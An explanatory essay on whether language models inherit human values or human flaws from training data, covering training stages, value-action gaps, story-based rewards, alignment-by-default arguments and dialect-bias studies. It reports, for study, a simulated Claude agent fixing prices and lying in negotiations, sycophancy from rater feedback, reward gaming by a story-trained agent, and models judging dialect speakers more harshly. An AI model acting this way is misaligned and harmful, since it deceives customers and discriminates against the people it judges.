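# Whether AI systems trained on human data inherit human values or human flaws, and whether training for success teaches them to exploit others

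## How models learn from human data, and what it means to inherit a value

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn to produce text mainly from text that people wrote. Writers disagree about what these models pick up besides grammar and facts. Some expect them to pick up human values, others expect prejudice and deceit, and a third group thinks the origin of the text matters less than what developers reward later in training. Judging between these views requires knowing which human data enters at which stage of training, and what it could mean for a program to inherit a value.

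### Pretraining

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The pieces are tokens: words, or parts of words. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the objective as a loss, meaning a number that training tries to push down:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

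For each document *x* in the collection *D*, the loss uses the probability that the model, with its current parameters *θ*, assigned to the actual token at each position *t*, given all the tokens before it. We add up the logarithms of these probabilities over each document, average the sums over documents, and flip the sign. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, while a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

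The loss formula has no term for truth or decency, so predicting an insult well lowers the loss as much as predicting an apology equally well. But to predict text well, a model has to learn something about what the text describes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which nobody can continue reliably without some grasp of multiplication. Similarly, predicting the next comment in a quarrel on a web forum requires some grasp of who is angry with whom, and why.

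Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue documents. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a base model as a document generator that reflects the biases in its data.

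*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the scale of training. It describes a family of models released with their training data and intermediate versions. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, from sources that included web pages and academic PDFs. In the next stage, called midtraining, they trained the models on another 100 billion tokens from chosen documents, favouring mathematics, code and general knowledge. They included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in that mix to prepare the models for later training, so the stages are not sharply separated.

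### Post-training

Post-training turns the document generator into an assistant or into an agent that carries out tasks. Developers usually combine three methods, each of which brings in a different kind of human data.

Imitation is the simplest of these. The model sees requests paired with good answers and learns to predict the answers, using the same loss as before. At first, people wrote most of these demonstrations. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly human-written. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o. So much of the human influence now comes indirectly, through models that learned from people.

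Training on human ratings, by contrast, starts with people reading two answers to the same request and picking the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly more often. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the rated pairs.) The ratings record only which answer particular people preferred on a particular day. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* puts "whose human feedback?" first among the objections to the method. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that such ratings can encourage sycophancy, where a model agrees with or flatters people even when that makes its answers less accurate, and that most collections of ratings record what people like in the short term, which may differ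 from what is good for them.

Some developers have a model rate answers. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model rates answers against it, so one document replaces thousands of human ratings. But *Who's in Charge?* finds that human feedback is still central to post-training, and Lambert concludes that AI feedback has not fully replaced it.

The newest of the three methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not rely on opinions about the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule. A program checks whether the sum is right or the code passes its tests. People still choose the problems and write the check, but beyond that they only decide what counts as success. This is the purest case of a success objective, a training signal that rewards an outcome whatever the means. The outcome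 could also be sales, votes or profit.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining, but it takes up a larger share of training time than the token counts suggest. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the pretraining figure. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for everything up to the base model and about 9 for post-training, which included repeated runs to find good settings. Lambert also notes that developers have been spending rapidly growing amounts of computation on reinforcement learning. Neither token counts nor training time shows how much a stage shapes a model's conduct, which has to be tested by experiment.

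### Describing, professing and acting on a value

Francis Heylighen, a theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defines values in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) as "systematic preferences", the criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. Human values, then, are the standards by which people judge actions and outcomes better or worse. But these standards differ between people, and the same person may profess one standard and practise another. Anyone who claims that a model has "human values" should therefore specify whose values they mean, and whether they mean the values those people profess or the ones they practise.

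A model can describe a value, profess it, or act on it. It describes loyalty when it explains what loyalty demands or predicts what a loyal friend would do next. It professes loyalty when it says, as the assistant, that loyalty matters and that it would be loyal. It acts on loyalty when it chooses the loyal option even if the task allows a disloyal one that would benefit it more. A model can describe or profess a value without acting on it. Here, inheriting a value means acquiring, from human data, a disposition to act on it.

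Marks and colleagues print a very short story that shows how easily these can differ. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it from a given opening. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a post as vice-president. She does not know that David has been seeking the same post for months. He protects his own ambitions instead of helping a friend, and writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance.

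To write that ending, a model has to represent the norm of friendship and its breach. It also has to represent that readers of references expect warmth, which is the only reason a lukewarm one can do damage without containing a lie or an insult. The passage is therefore good evidence that the model can describe the value, but it is no evidence that the model professes any value, because the assistant never speaks and nobody in the story recommends David's conduct. The treachery is also David's and not the model's, since the base model only continued a text plausibly. It would have done that equally well if David had suppressed his disappointment and praised her highly.

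The story therefore supports neither side of the argument about inheritance. David's behavior, whether treacherous or noble, does not show whether the model itself is inclined to betray people or be loyal to them. A better test would put the model in David's position. It would write references on behalf of a client who wants the same job as Linda, and it would be scored on whether the client gets the job. Researchers could then examine what it writes about Linda.

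The values a model states can also differ from the actions it chooses. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, in settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics such as health or religion. They also had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. In a scenario about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected "social power" as a value but chose the action that expressed it. On a score of agreement where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini did best of the models tested, at 0.56, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18. The gap looks smaller in a plain count, where GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its statement in about 15 per cent of cases.

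Choosing between two options is a limited test of how a model acts, so *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used written advice instead. Four models first stated which of ten basic values they would encourage in someone facing a dilemma, then wrote the advice, and another model identified the values in it. Agreement between the stated values and those in the advice was between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Having the models reason first lowered agreement in three of the four, including GPT-4o, and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash.

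However, if the advice never touched on a value, the researchers counted it as neutral towards that value. A model that endorsed benevolence and then gave brief, sensible advice about a mortgage would therefore count as a mismatch without having done anything unkind. Some of the gap between stated values and advice comes from such omissions, but the figures do not show how much. Neither experiment put the model in David's situation, where it would have gained by dropping the value. Still, the two studies show that a model's statement of its values is weak evidence about what it will go on to write.

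Heylighen would object that even perfect consistency is not enough for real valuing. He argues that organisms have inherent values because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a language model has only "acquired preferences" taken from its designers and users. He may be right, but the model's disposition is what matters to a person given a bad reference, and inheritance in the sense used here requires only that disposition.

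### Flaws, and harmful ways of competing

Human flaws are patterns in human thought and conduct that people themselves condemn on reflection, such as prejudice, systematic error, deceit and cruelty. This definition necessarily depends on human values. Because people condemn these patterns, training text will often contain both the flaw and the condemnation, such as an account of a swindle followed by outrage at it. A model that learns to predict such text learns about both.

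Competition is not one of the listed flaws. Suppose a firm wants to sell more kettles. It can add a switch that turns the kettle off when the water boils, or it can just print "switches itself off" on the box. Both raise sales and may take customers from a rival, so whether someone loses can't be the whole difference. The two also differ in how the firm gains. Buyers choose the better kettle because it gives them something they want, and they would buy it even if there were no rival. The false label brings in extra money only from buyers who pay for a switch that isn't there, and they would stop buying if they knew.

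A harmful competitive strategy succeeds by imposing a loss on others. Examples include deceiving customers and fixing prices, since the sellers' extra profit is the buyers' extra cost. David's reference also qualifies, but if he had applied and been the stronger candidate, Linda would still have lost the job and nobody would have had grounds to complain. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximize profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs.

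Suppose an AI agent takes over the kettle firm's work and earns one point per kettle sold. The honest switch and the false label can earn the same score. Unless the reward also accounts for returned kettles or angry buyers, training gives the agent no reason to prefer the switch, and may favor the label if it is cheaper. Anything that keeps the agent from using the false label would then have to come from outside the reward.

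### Three views and where they part

Heylighen argues that language models learn human values by learning to predict human text. On this view, authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, so a model that predicts their sentences gives ethical answers by default.

Another view is based on the prejudices, mistakes and lies that human data also contains. A model that learns to predict all of this data learns those patterns too, and may act on them without being asked.

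People who focus on the later training think that reward determines how a model behaves. They argue that a model trained to win will learn whatever helps it win, including ways of harming others, whether or not a human ever wrote about them.

The first two views disagree about which human patterns a model falls back on, and that may depend more on the setting than on the average of the text. In Heylighen's example, a model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. The same kind of prediction produced Linda's bad reference. Both completions were likely in their contexts, so anyone who claims that models are "ethical by default" must also argue for which settings an assistant will find itself in and which character it will take itself to be playing.

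Proponents of the third view challenge the other two by asking how much of the pretrained disposition survives later training. Post-training might mostly select and refine a character that the model has already learned to simulate, as Marks and colleagues propose, or it might build habits that have little to do with any character in the text. Much also depends on whether harmful behavior receives more reward than the alternatives, and on whether the model happens to try it often enough in training for the reward to make it common.

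## The view that learning human culture brings human values with it

The most hopeful account of what language models inherit starts from the fact that people rarely describe the world without judging it. Novelists show which characters behaved badly, restaurant critics complain about rude waiters, and a text message about a late train usually contains a grumble. On this view, predicting text requires some grasp of what it describes, so a model that can guess the critic's next sentence has learned which conduct the critic will resent. If likely continuations mostly express acceptable conduct, the model will behave acceptably by default, without anyone having written rules for it.

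The first two steps are hard to dispute. In the story about Linda's reference, a base model used the norms of friendship to write a convincing betrayal. But the same story gives reason to doubt the last step, from learning human culture to having human values. Some writers who agree that models absorb culture don't take that step.

### Heylighen's account of how text carries values

Heylighen starts with how hard it is to write values down. Someone choosing a product weighs safety, price, looks, the effort of fetching it and much else. Even with only 24 criteria, he asks what number would express elegance, whether sustainability should count three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and whether adding the scores makes sense at all. People also apply many criteria without noticing. A programmer who writes down a short list anyway runs into what the computer scientist Stuart Russell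 calls the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food.

Training on text can avoid this problem because writers who want their readers' approval have already done the weighing. Public documents rarely lay out plans to embezzle money, and those that mention embezzlement usually condemn it. The probabilities a model uses to pick its next words therefore already reflect the writers' values. Heylighen's example is a sentence about killing innocent people, which he considers practically certain not to end with "a type of motor sport".

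He explains this filter using the vicarious selector, a concept from Donald T. Campbell, who founded the study of knowledge as a product of evolution. A vicarious selector is an inner mechanism that rejects an option before it can have bad consequences. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. A language model's learned probabilities similarly exclude an unacceptable sentence before any reader can object.

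Heylighen also argues that a model learns knowledge and values together. His target is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Suppose a program had to find the best 500-word answer to a question by scoring every possible answer against a separate list of values. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of candidates would be

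$$10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000},$$

which no computer could ever work through. This is a case of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to matter. A language model avoids it by considering only the next few words that its training has made plausible, and plausible words tend to be both factually correct and socially acceptable. On this account nobody could remove the values and leave the intelligence intact.

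Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and eventually uses people as raw material. In Heylighen's view, a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would look into machines and materials, and might discover a molecular process that works on living tissue. But it would never propose turning people into paperclips, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step, except, he admits, the commentaries on Bostrom. *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer*, a forum post written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, had already made a similar suggestion. Its author understood the paperclip scenario to involve a powerful system without a good model of human psychology and ethics, and thought that progress in learning from language made such systems easier to avoid. Heylighen goes further and uses the argument against the prediction that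 an advanced AI would seek power whatever its goal.

The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs some way to tell what is relevant, but not that its criteria have to be moral. A burglar's knowledge and preferences are as entangled as anyone else's, and he too ignores nearly everything on the street but notices the unlit window and the dog.

Implausibility also protects against bizarre harms much better than against ordinary ones. No manual recommends human flesh as a raw material, but businesses have often used misleading labels and secretly agreed on prices. The false "switches itself off" claim on the kettle box would be plausible in a sales plan. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in a simulated business, as human sellers have often done in real ones.

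And "practically certain not to occur" is a claim about a single answer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices in the course of a job, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful. The chance of at least one harmful choice is then

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or nearly 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a default that is good enough for a chatbot might not be good enough for an agent.

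Heylighen thinks training on human feedback strengthens the values a model learns by default, but he still wants guardrails, meaning training to refuse certain requests and methods. He points out that an assistant trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss with. He also expects that forcing a model to maximise one measure would push it towards loopholes and away from the many values it had learned. A success objective is such a measure, so his optimism applies to models that still work mainly by continuing text plausibly, and much less to models that developers have trained hard on sales or profit.

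### Models as carriers of culture

Other writers agree that models absorb human culture but draw no conclusion about how well the models will behave. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe large models as a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated. A cultural technology changes how culture passes from one mind to another, as writing and sound recording did. They also compare the models to markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, and consider it a basic mistake to discuss them mainly as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

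A library contains human culture, from sermons to a poisoner's memoirs, but we don't ask whether the library itself has good values. If a language model is more like a library than a librarian, then that question makes little sense for the model too, and we should instead ask who uses it and how it affects the culture it passes on.

This comparison gives no reason to expect AI models to behave well, and it isn't meant to. Markets and bureaucracies have no motives either, and they can still ruin people. The comparison also becomes less helpful once a company gives a model a bank account and tells it to run a shop, because somebody then has to predict whether the model will cheat the customers, whether or not they would call it an "agent".

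### Rewards built from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) that an AI able to understand stories could learn the values that the storytellers' culture holds tacitly. They expected such a system to avoid "psychotic-appearing behavior except under the most extreme circumstances", as quoted in R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways*.

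The Quixote system, which predates today's language models, turns stories into a reward for reinforcement learning instead of learning by predicting text. *Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, explains the process. The software first groups sentences with similar meanings into events, so that "she paid the pharmacist" and "Tom handed over the money" could count as the same event. It discards sentences that don't fit any event and works out the orders in which events can happen. Then it arranges the stories in a tree, where each path from the root is one story and stories with the same beginning share a path until they diverge.

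An agent then explores a simulated world by trial and error. Whenever it carries out the next event on one of the branches, it moves along the tree and earns

$$r = 10 \times (\text{share of the stories that contain the event}).$$

The agent loses one point for any other step. Because it has to keep moving along the tree, it can't collect endless points by walking in and out of the same building.

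Harrison and colleagues tested this in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town where the agent had to bring medicine home and could either buy or steal it. Stealing was quicker, because a buyer had to ask for the medicine first. The researchers wrote 213 stories and matched the events to the agent's possible actions by hand. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got examined, withdrew money from the bank, bought the medicine and went home. If it couldn't get a prescription, it bought a weaker medicine that didn't need one. The researchers also showed people replays of this agent, called Quixote, alongside replays of an agent rewarded only for coming home with medicine. In 74 of 108 comparisons, people thought the Quixote agent behaved more like a human.

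This good conduct depended on a few rewards. The researchers removed single events from the tree to imitate cases where the software fails to match part of a story to an action. Most removals did no harm, but the agent went back to stealing when they removed withdrawing money or buying either medicine. If each step loses the agent a point, asking and paying loses it two points, while stealing loses it one. The agent also stole when the software matched "buy" to both purchasing the medicine and just picking it up, unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra step.

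In remarks quoted in a LessWrong post about the paper, Riedl said Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal". In the sense used here, the agent did acquire a disposition from human stories, but it lasted only as long as the points for buying outweighed the penalty for the extra step. Language models learn from far more text, and nobody has to match their sentences to actions by hand. Still, the experiment is an example of how little a value taken from stories may count when the reward favours something else.

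### Alignment by default

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want it to pursue. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asked whether ordinary training could achieve this without any special technique, and gave it a chance of about 10 per cent. He separated learning human values from acting on them and gave a rough probability for each.

A computer model that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they will do, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values. Yet nobody could tell it to "promote what these people value" without first specifying which pattern among the molecules is their values. Wentworth calls the link between that pattern and the rest of the model an embedding, and he thinks finding it, or "pointing to" the values, is harder than learning them.

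Real neural networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. A network trained to predict images often ends up with a single unit, or a simple combination of units, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps what matters at a distance and drops details such as the position of each cell. He suspects that human values are part of a similar summary of what humans are like. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that networks trained for prediction will contain a simple embedding of human values.

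Reward models offer some support for this view. Developers often build one by adding a small layer to a language model that has already learned from text, and this layer is enough to predict which answers people will prefer. The information needed for that prediction must therefore be fairly easy to extract from what the language model has already learned. But people's ratings of answers can differ from what they value.

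Wentworth next considers the problem of training on imperfect data. Any data developers collect about human wishes is only a proxy for those wishes. If raters reward answers that sound helpful, a model could score well either by using its existing understanding of human values to be helpful or by working out what impresses raters. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough for the first strategy to work but too noisy for the model to discover the second. He isn't sure that any data meets both conditions, and he expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. Given a simple embedding, he puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying this by the earlier 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall figure.

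Wentworth expects the most likely failure to be a system that training has optimised to look as if it works. Developers who keep whatever seems to behave well would keep that system too. But if alignment by default did succeed, he thinks it would be better than many deliberate methods, because the system would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values and could help build its successors without errors compounding. Nobody would know for sure, though, whether it had succeeded.

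Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose were far more confident. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) reports that their essay puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, though Byrnes is much more pessimistic. Belrose has denied that their arguments require advanced AI to resemble a language model. They require only that developers can adjust a network's inner workings directly during training, which nobody can do with a person. That would be a reason to expect that developers can instil values in a model, and it would apply equally to a model that had never been trained on human writing.

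### Knowing a value and caring about it

Pretraining corrects a model's mistakes about people. If a model misjudges what a jealous colleague in a story will do next, it predicts the text badly, and training adjusts it. But training doesn't correct a model that predicts the colleague perfectly and would treat others just as he does. So a model might learn human values thoroughly without being inclined to act on them.

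*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to Pope and Belrose, develops this worry. It predicts that an AI will easily anticipate what people want, but will care about things that coincide with those wants under the narrow conditions of training. As the AI's situation and abilities change, what it cares about would stop matching what people want. The reply compares this to birth control. Evolution shaped people by how many descendants their ancestors left, and people understand very well how to have descendants, but the motivation did not carry over, and many choose not to.

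Heylighen's account contains an answer to the objection that a model could know human values without caring about them. A text predictor has no separate motives that could conflict with its knowledge. The same probabilities represent what a decent person would say and determine what the model says. If the model reliably produces the decent continuation when it is the one acting, it has the disposition to be decent, and caring requires nothing more.

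That answer works if the decent continuation stays the most likely one in unfamiliar situations. We can't test this by observing a model's good manners in everyday conversation, because both sides expect them there. The two sides disagree about cases where the model could gain something by dropping a human value, or where its situation looks unlike anything people have written about.

### Villains and admired rule-breakers

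Riedl saw the bad behaviour in literature as an advantage. In Vice's *AI Can Learn Values From Reading*, he says that we have no user manual for human culture, but that stories give us many examples of good guys and bad guys. A child who hears Cinderella learns from the stepsisters as well as from the heroine. In Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Quixote is meant to be rewarded for acting like the protagonist instead of the antagonist.

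This works best if somebody has labelled the characters as good or bad. The later paper *Learning norms from stories* took its training data from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly. Most stories don't have such clear labels. Robin Hood is a protagonist whom readers cheer on, but he steals, so an agent rewarded for imitating him would learn to steal.

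Quixote's formula gives more weight to events that appear in more of the stories, so one story about an outlaw among hundreds about honest shoppers would make little difference. But the formula measures how common an event is, not whether people approve of it. In a collection of heist stories, the robbery would get the highest weight. The same research group used Quixote with crowdsourced stories about a bank robbery.

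Language models have an advantage here, because they also learn from what people write about stories. In reviews and school essays, people explain that readers admire Robin Hood for defying a corrupt sheriff and helping the poor, and wouldn't admire him for robbing a widow. A model that has learned this can probably judge the outlaw about as well as most readers, but it can also write a convincing account of his next robbery. Which it does depends on the role it is playing.

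*A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that deception, power-seeking and crime are part of human nature and have evolutionary causes, and that people live together tolerably well because laws, policing and economic incentives keep selfishness in check. If so, even a perfect copy of a normal person would need similar checks. People who expect AI to learn good values from human text may be crediting the text with good behaviour that partly depends on enforcement.

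### What people write and what they do

Heylighen's argument depends on people being selective about what they write, so that text over-represents the values they profess. If they recorded everything they did, including every petty theft and broken promise, the probable continuations of their text would be much less admirable. A defender could reasonably welcome this over-representation, since most people would prefer an assistant that follows their professed standards rather than their habits.

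But authors write for particular readers, and readers differ in what they find acceptable. Some would even welcome a guide to cheating pensioners. So the filter passes on the values of many different audiences, and the wording of a request may determine which of them the model draws on. A model might also learn the filter itself, by learning to say what readers will approve of. It would then give good answers to questions about values, but those answers would be a much weaker guarantee of how it acts. This would explain the mismatches that Shen and colleagues found between models' stated values and their choices, though other explanations also fit.

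Writers also leave out ordinary decency. People rarely write that they paid for their milk and didn't hurt the cashier. Harrison and colleagues list this among the difficulties of learning from stories, since writers skip steps that seem too obvious to mention. Their removal experiment shows how much an omission could matter. If every pharmacy story had left out the payment, Quixote would have had no reward for paying, and the agent would have stolen the medicine. A language model trained on billions of documents will encounter the missing step somewhere, perhaps in a complaint about a shoplifter. Still, people write about decent behaviour less often than they practise it, so the text may understate how decent people are in some ways, though it may overstate it in others.

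### Goals copied in the first person

Stuart Russell raises a further objection, which would hold even if all human text came from admirable people. When someone writes "I want to be rich", a good assistant should learn that the author wants to be rich. A machine that copies the goal literally ends up with the goal of becoming rich itself, because "I" now refers to the machine.

A goal that is harmless in a person can be dangerous in a program that copies it. We expect parents to put their own children first and think less of those who don't. A program that copied this preference literally would put first whatever counted as its own offspring, perhaps later versions of itself. Removing villains from the training text would not prevent this, because good parents have the same preference.

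Pharmacy World has a mild version of the problem. The agent went to the clinic and was examined, as the patient in the stories does. That is fine for a simulated townsperson, but Georgia Tech presented the method with the example of a robot that collects a prescription for a human. A robot that copied the stories faithfully would go to the doctor to be examined itself.

Heylighen thinks language models have only acquired preferences, and would reply that they have no goals of their own to associate with the word "I". People compete for wealth and status because natural selection favoured those who did, whereas developers and customers select models for being useful. However, he thinks AI agents selected for copying themselves could evolve selfish values.

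There is also evidence that models can keep track of whose goal is whose. When the base model continued the story about Linda, it kept her ambition separate from David's. A model that can do this doesn't have to adopt every wish it reads in the first person.

The model has to use "I" to refer to something when it speaks as the assistant, but its pretraining text contains very little written by assistants who care only about someone else's wishes. Developers provide most of the training for that role in post-training, by rewarding the model for serving the user. If they succeed, when a user types "I want to be rich", the model tries to make the user rich. This removes the confusion about whose goal it is, but it doesn't protect other people, such as customers who buy a kettle with a false label.

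## The view that models inherit human flaws

Heylighen's argument relies on readers to filter what authors write, but readers have accepted much that people now condemn. A novelist in 1900 could give a character the supposed vices of a whole nation without offending many readers, and old novels are also training data. A model that didn't predict the prejudices in such books would predict the books less accurately. On this view, anyone who expects a language model to absorb decency from text should also expect it to absorb contempt.

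The training text is also a poor sample of humanity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite an estimate that African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training collections. One reason is that developers filter out pages that look toxic or badly written, and these filters disproportionately remove text in this dialect. A model may therefore learn about a group mostly from what other people write about it.

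### Bias in word associations

In 2017, before today's language models existed, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured the prejudice that word embeddings had absorbed from text. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear around it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that their measure adapts a psychological test that times people's reactions to reveal which ideas they associate.

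The measure compares vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones, the association is

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b).$$

To compare two groups of words *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects, we take the difference between their average associations and divide it by the standard deviation of *s* across all the words in both groups:

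$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}.$$

In an invented example, "rose" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, so its association is 0.20. "Wasp" has 0.08 and 0.23, so its association is −0.15. If both words are typical of their groups and the standard deviation is 0.2, then *d* is 0.35 / 0.2 = 1.75, a very large gap. A permutation test then shuffles the words between the two groups to measure how often chance alone would produce a gap that big.

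Caliskan and colleagues' test with flowers and insects found harmless associations, such as wasps with unpleasantness. When they replaced the flowers and insects with people's first names, European-American names came out more pleasant than African-American ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) later supported this result with larger sets of words. Caliskan and colleagues concluded that "text corpora contain recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019).

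This is strong evidence that prejudice in text gets into what a program learns, but weaker evidence of an inherited flaw, because a list of numbers doesn't do anything to people. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) raises the further problem that the measure mixes prejudices people state openly with those that show only in their reactions, and these can differ a lot.

### Judging people by their dialect

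*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) separated the two in 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers adapted the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy".

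They put each tweet into sentences such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next. Nothing in the sentence mentioned race. The score for an adjective *x* is in essence an average log ratio over the *n* pairs:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American English})}{P(x\mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in Standard American English})}$$

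A score of zero means dialect made no difference on average, and a score of 0.18 means the adjective was typically about 20 per cent more likely after the African American version.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its five strongest associations were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. When they gave it only text in African American English, its strongest associations with the speaker were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Across the models, the adjectives drawn from dialect most closely matched the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study, and were even less favourable. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain it.

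The comparison with 1933 needs some care because the people in that study picked adjectives for a named group, whereas the models judged the writers of particular tweets. To find out whether the models are more prejudiced than people, researchers would have to show people the same tweets.

When a model completes "a person who says this tends to be" with an adjective, it may only be predicting what a prejudiced writer would put next. The researchers' other experiments are harder to explain this way, because in those the models chose between outcomes. They matched speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of the standard dialect with psychologist, professor and economist. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), also describes imaginary trials in which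 the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for writers of African American English and 22.8 per cent for the others.

The 6.6-percentage-point difference in convictions comes from dialect alone. A tendency to convict people for how they write is a disposition to act on a prejudice, even though no court would hold such a trial and the models only ranked two possible words.

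Hofmann and colleagues attribute the models' prejudice against Black dialect to web text, which includes "Mock Ebonics", a written parody of Black speech. They suggest that openly racist text has less effect because developers recognise it, filter it out and train against it, while few people notice prejudice about dialect.

### Retests on newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, but a later study found similar bias in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking them yes-or-no questions about short texts. When a text was in African American English, all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable, by an average of about 30 percentage points. Sixteen were also less likely to call the writer intelligent, and the average drop across all 19 was 18 points.

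The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. This gap is weaker evidence of prejudice than its size suggests, because a model could correctly report that American employers regard the dialect as informal without being biased against the author. That explanation doesn't apply to the intelligence ratings. However, the hireability and intelligence results come from only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed from a list of the dialect's known features, and none of the 19 models was released in 2026.

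Törnberg also tested 211 short biographies written in standard dialect, changing only the person's name. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. This is the opposite of what researchers find when they send human employers identical applications under different names. But 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models to pass the best-known test of racial bias in hiring, overcorrected, and left the rest of the stereotype unchanged.

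*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) suggests that the bias is smaller. The study gave ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 260 statements in each of four varieties of English, and the models judged the speakers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17 per cent more likely after African American English than after the standard dialect. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of trivial differences, such as whether a speaker liked red or blue.

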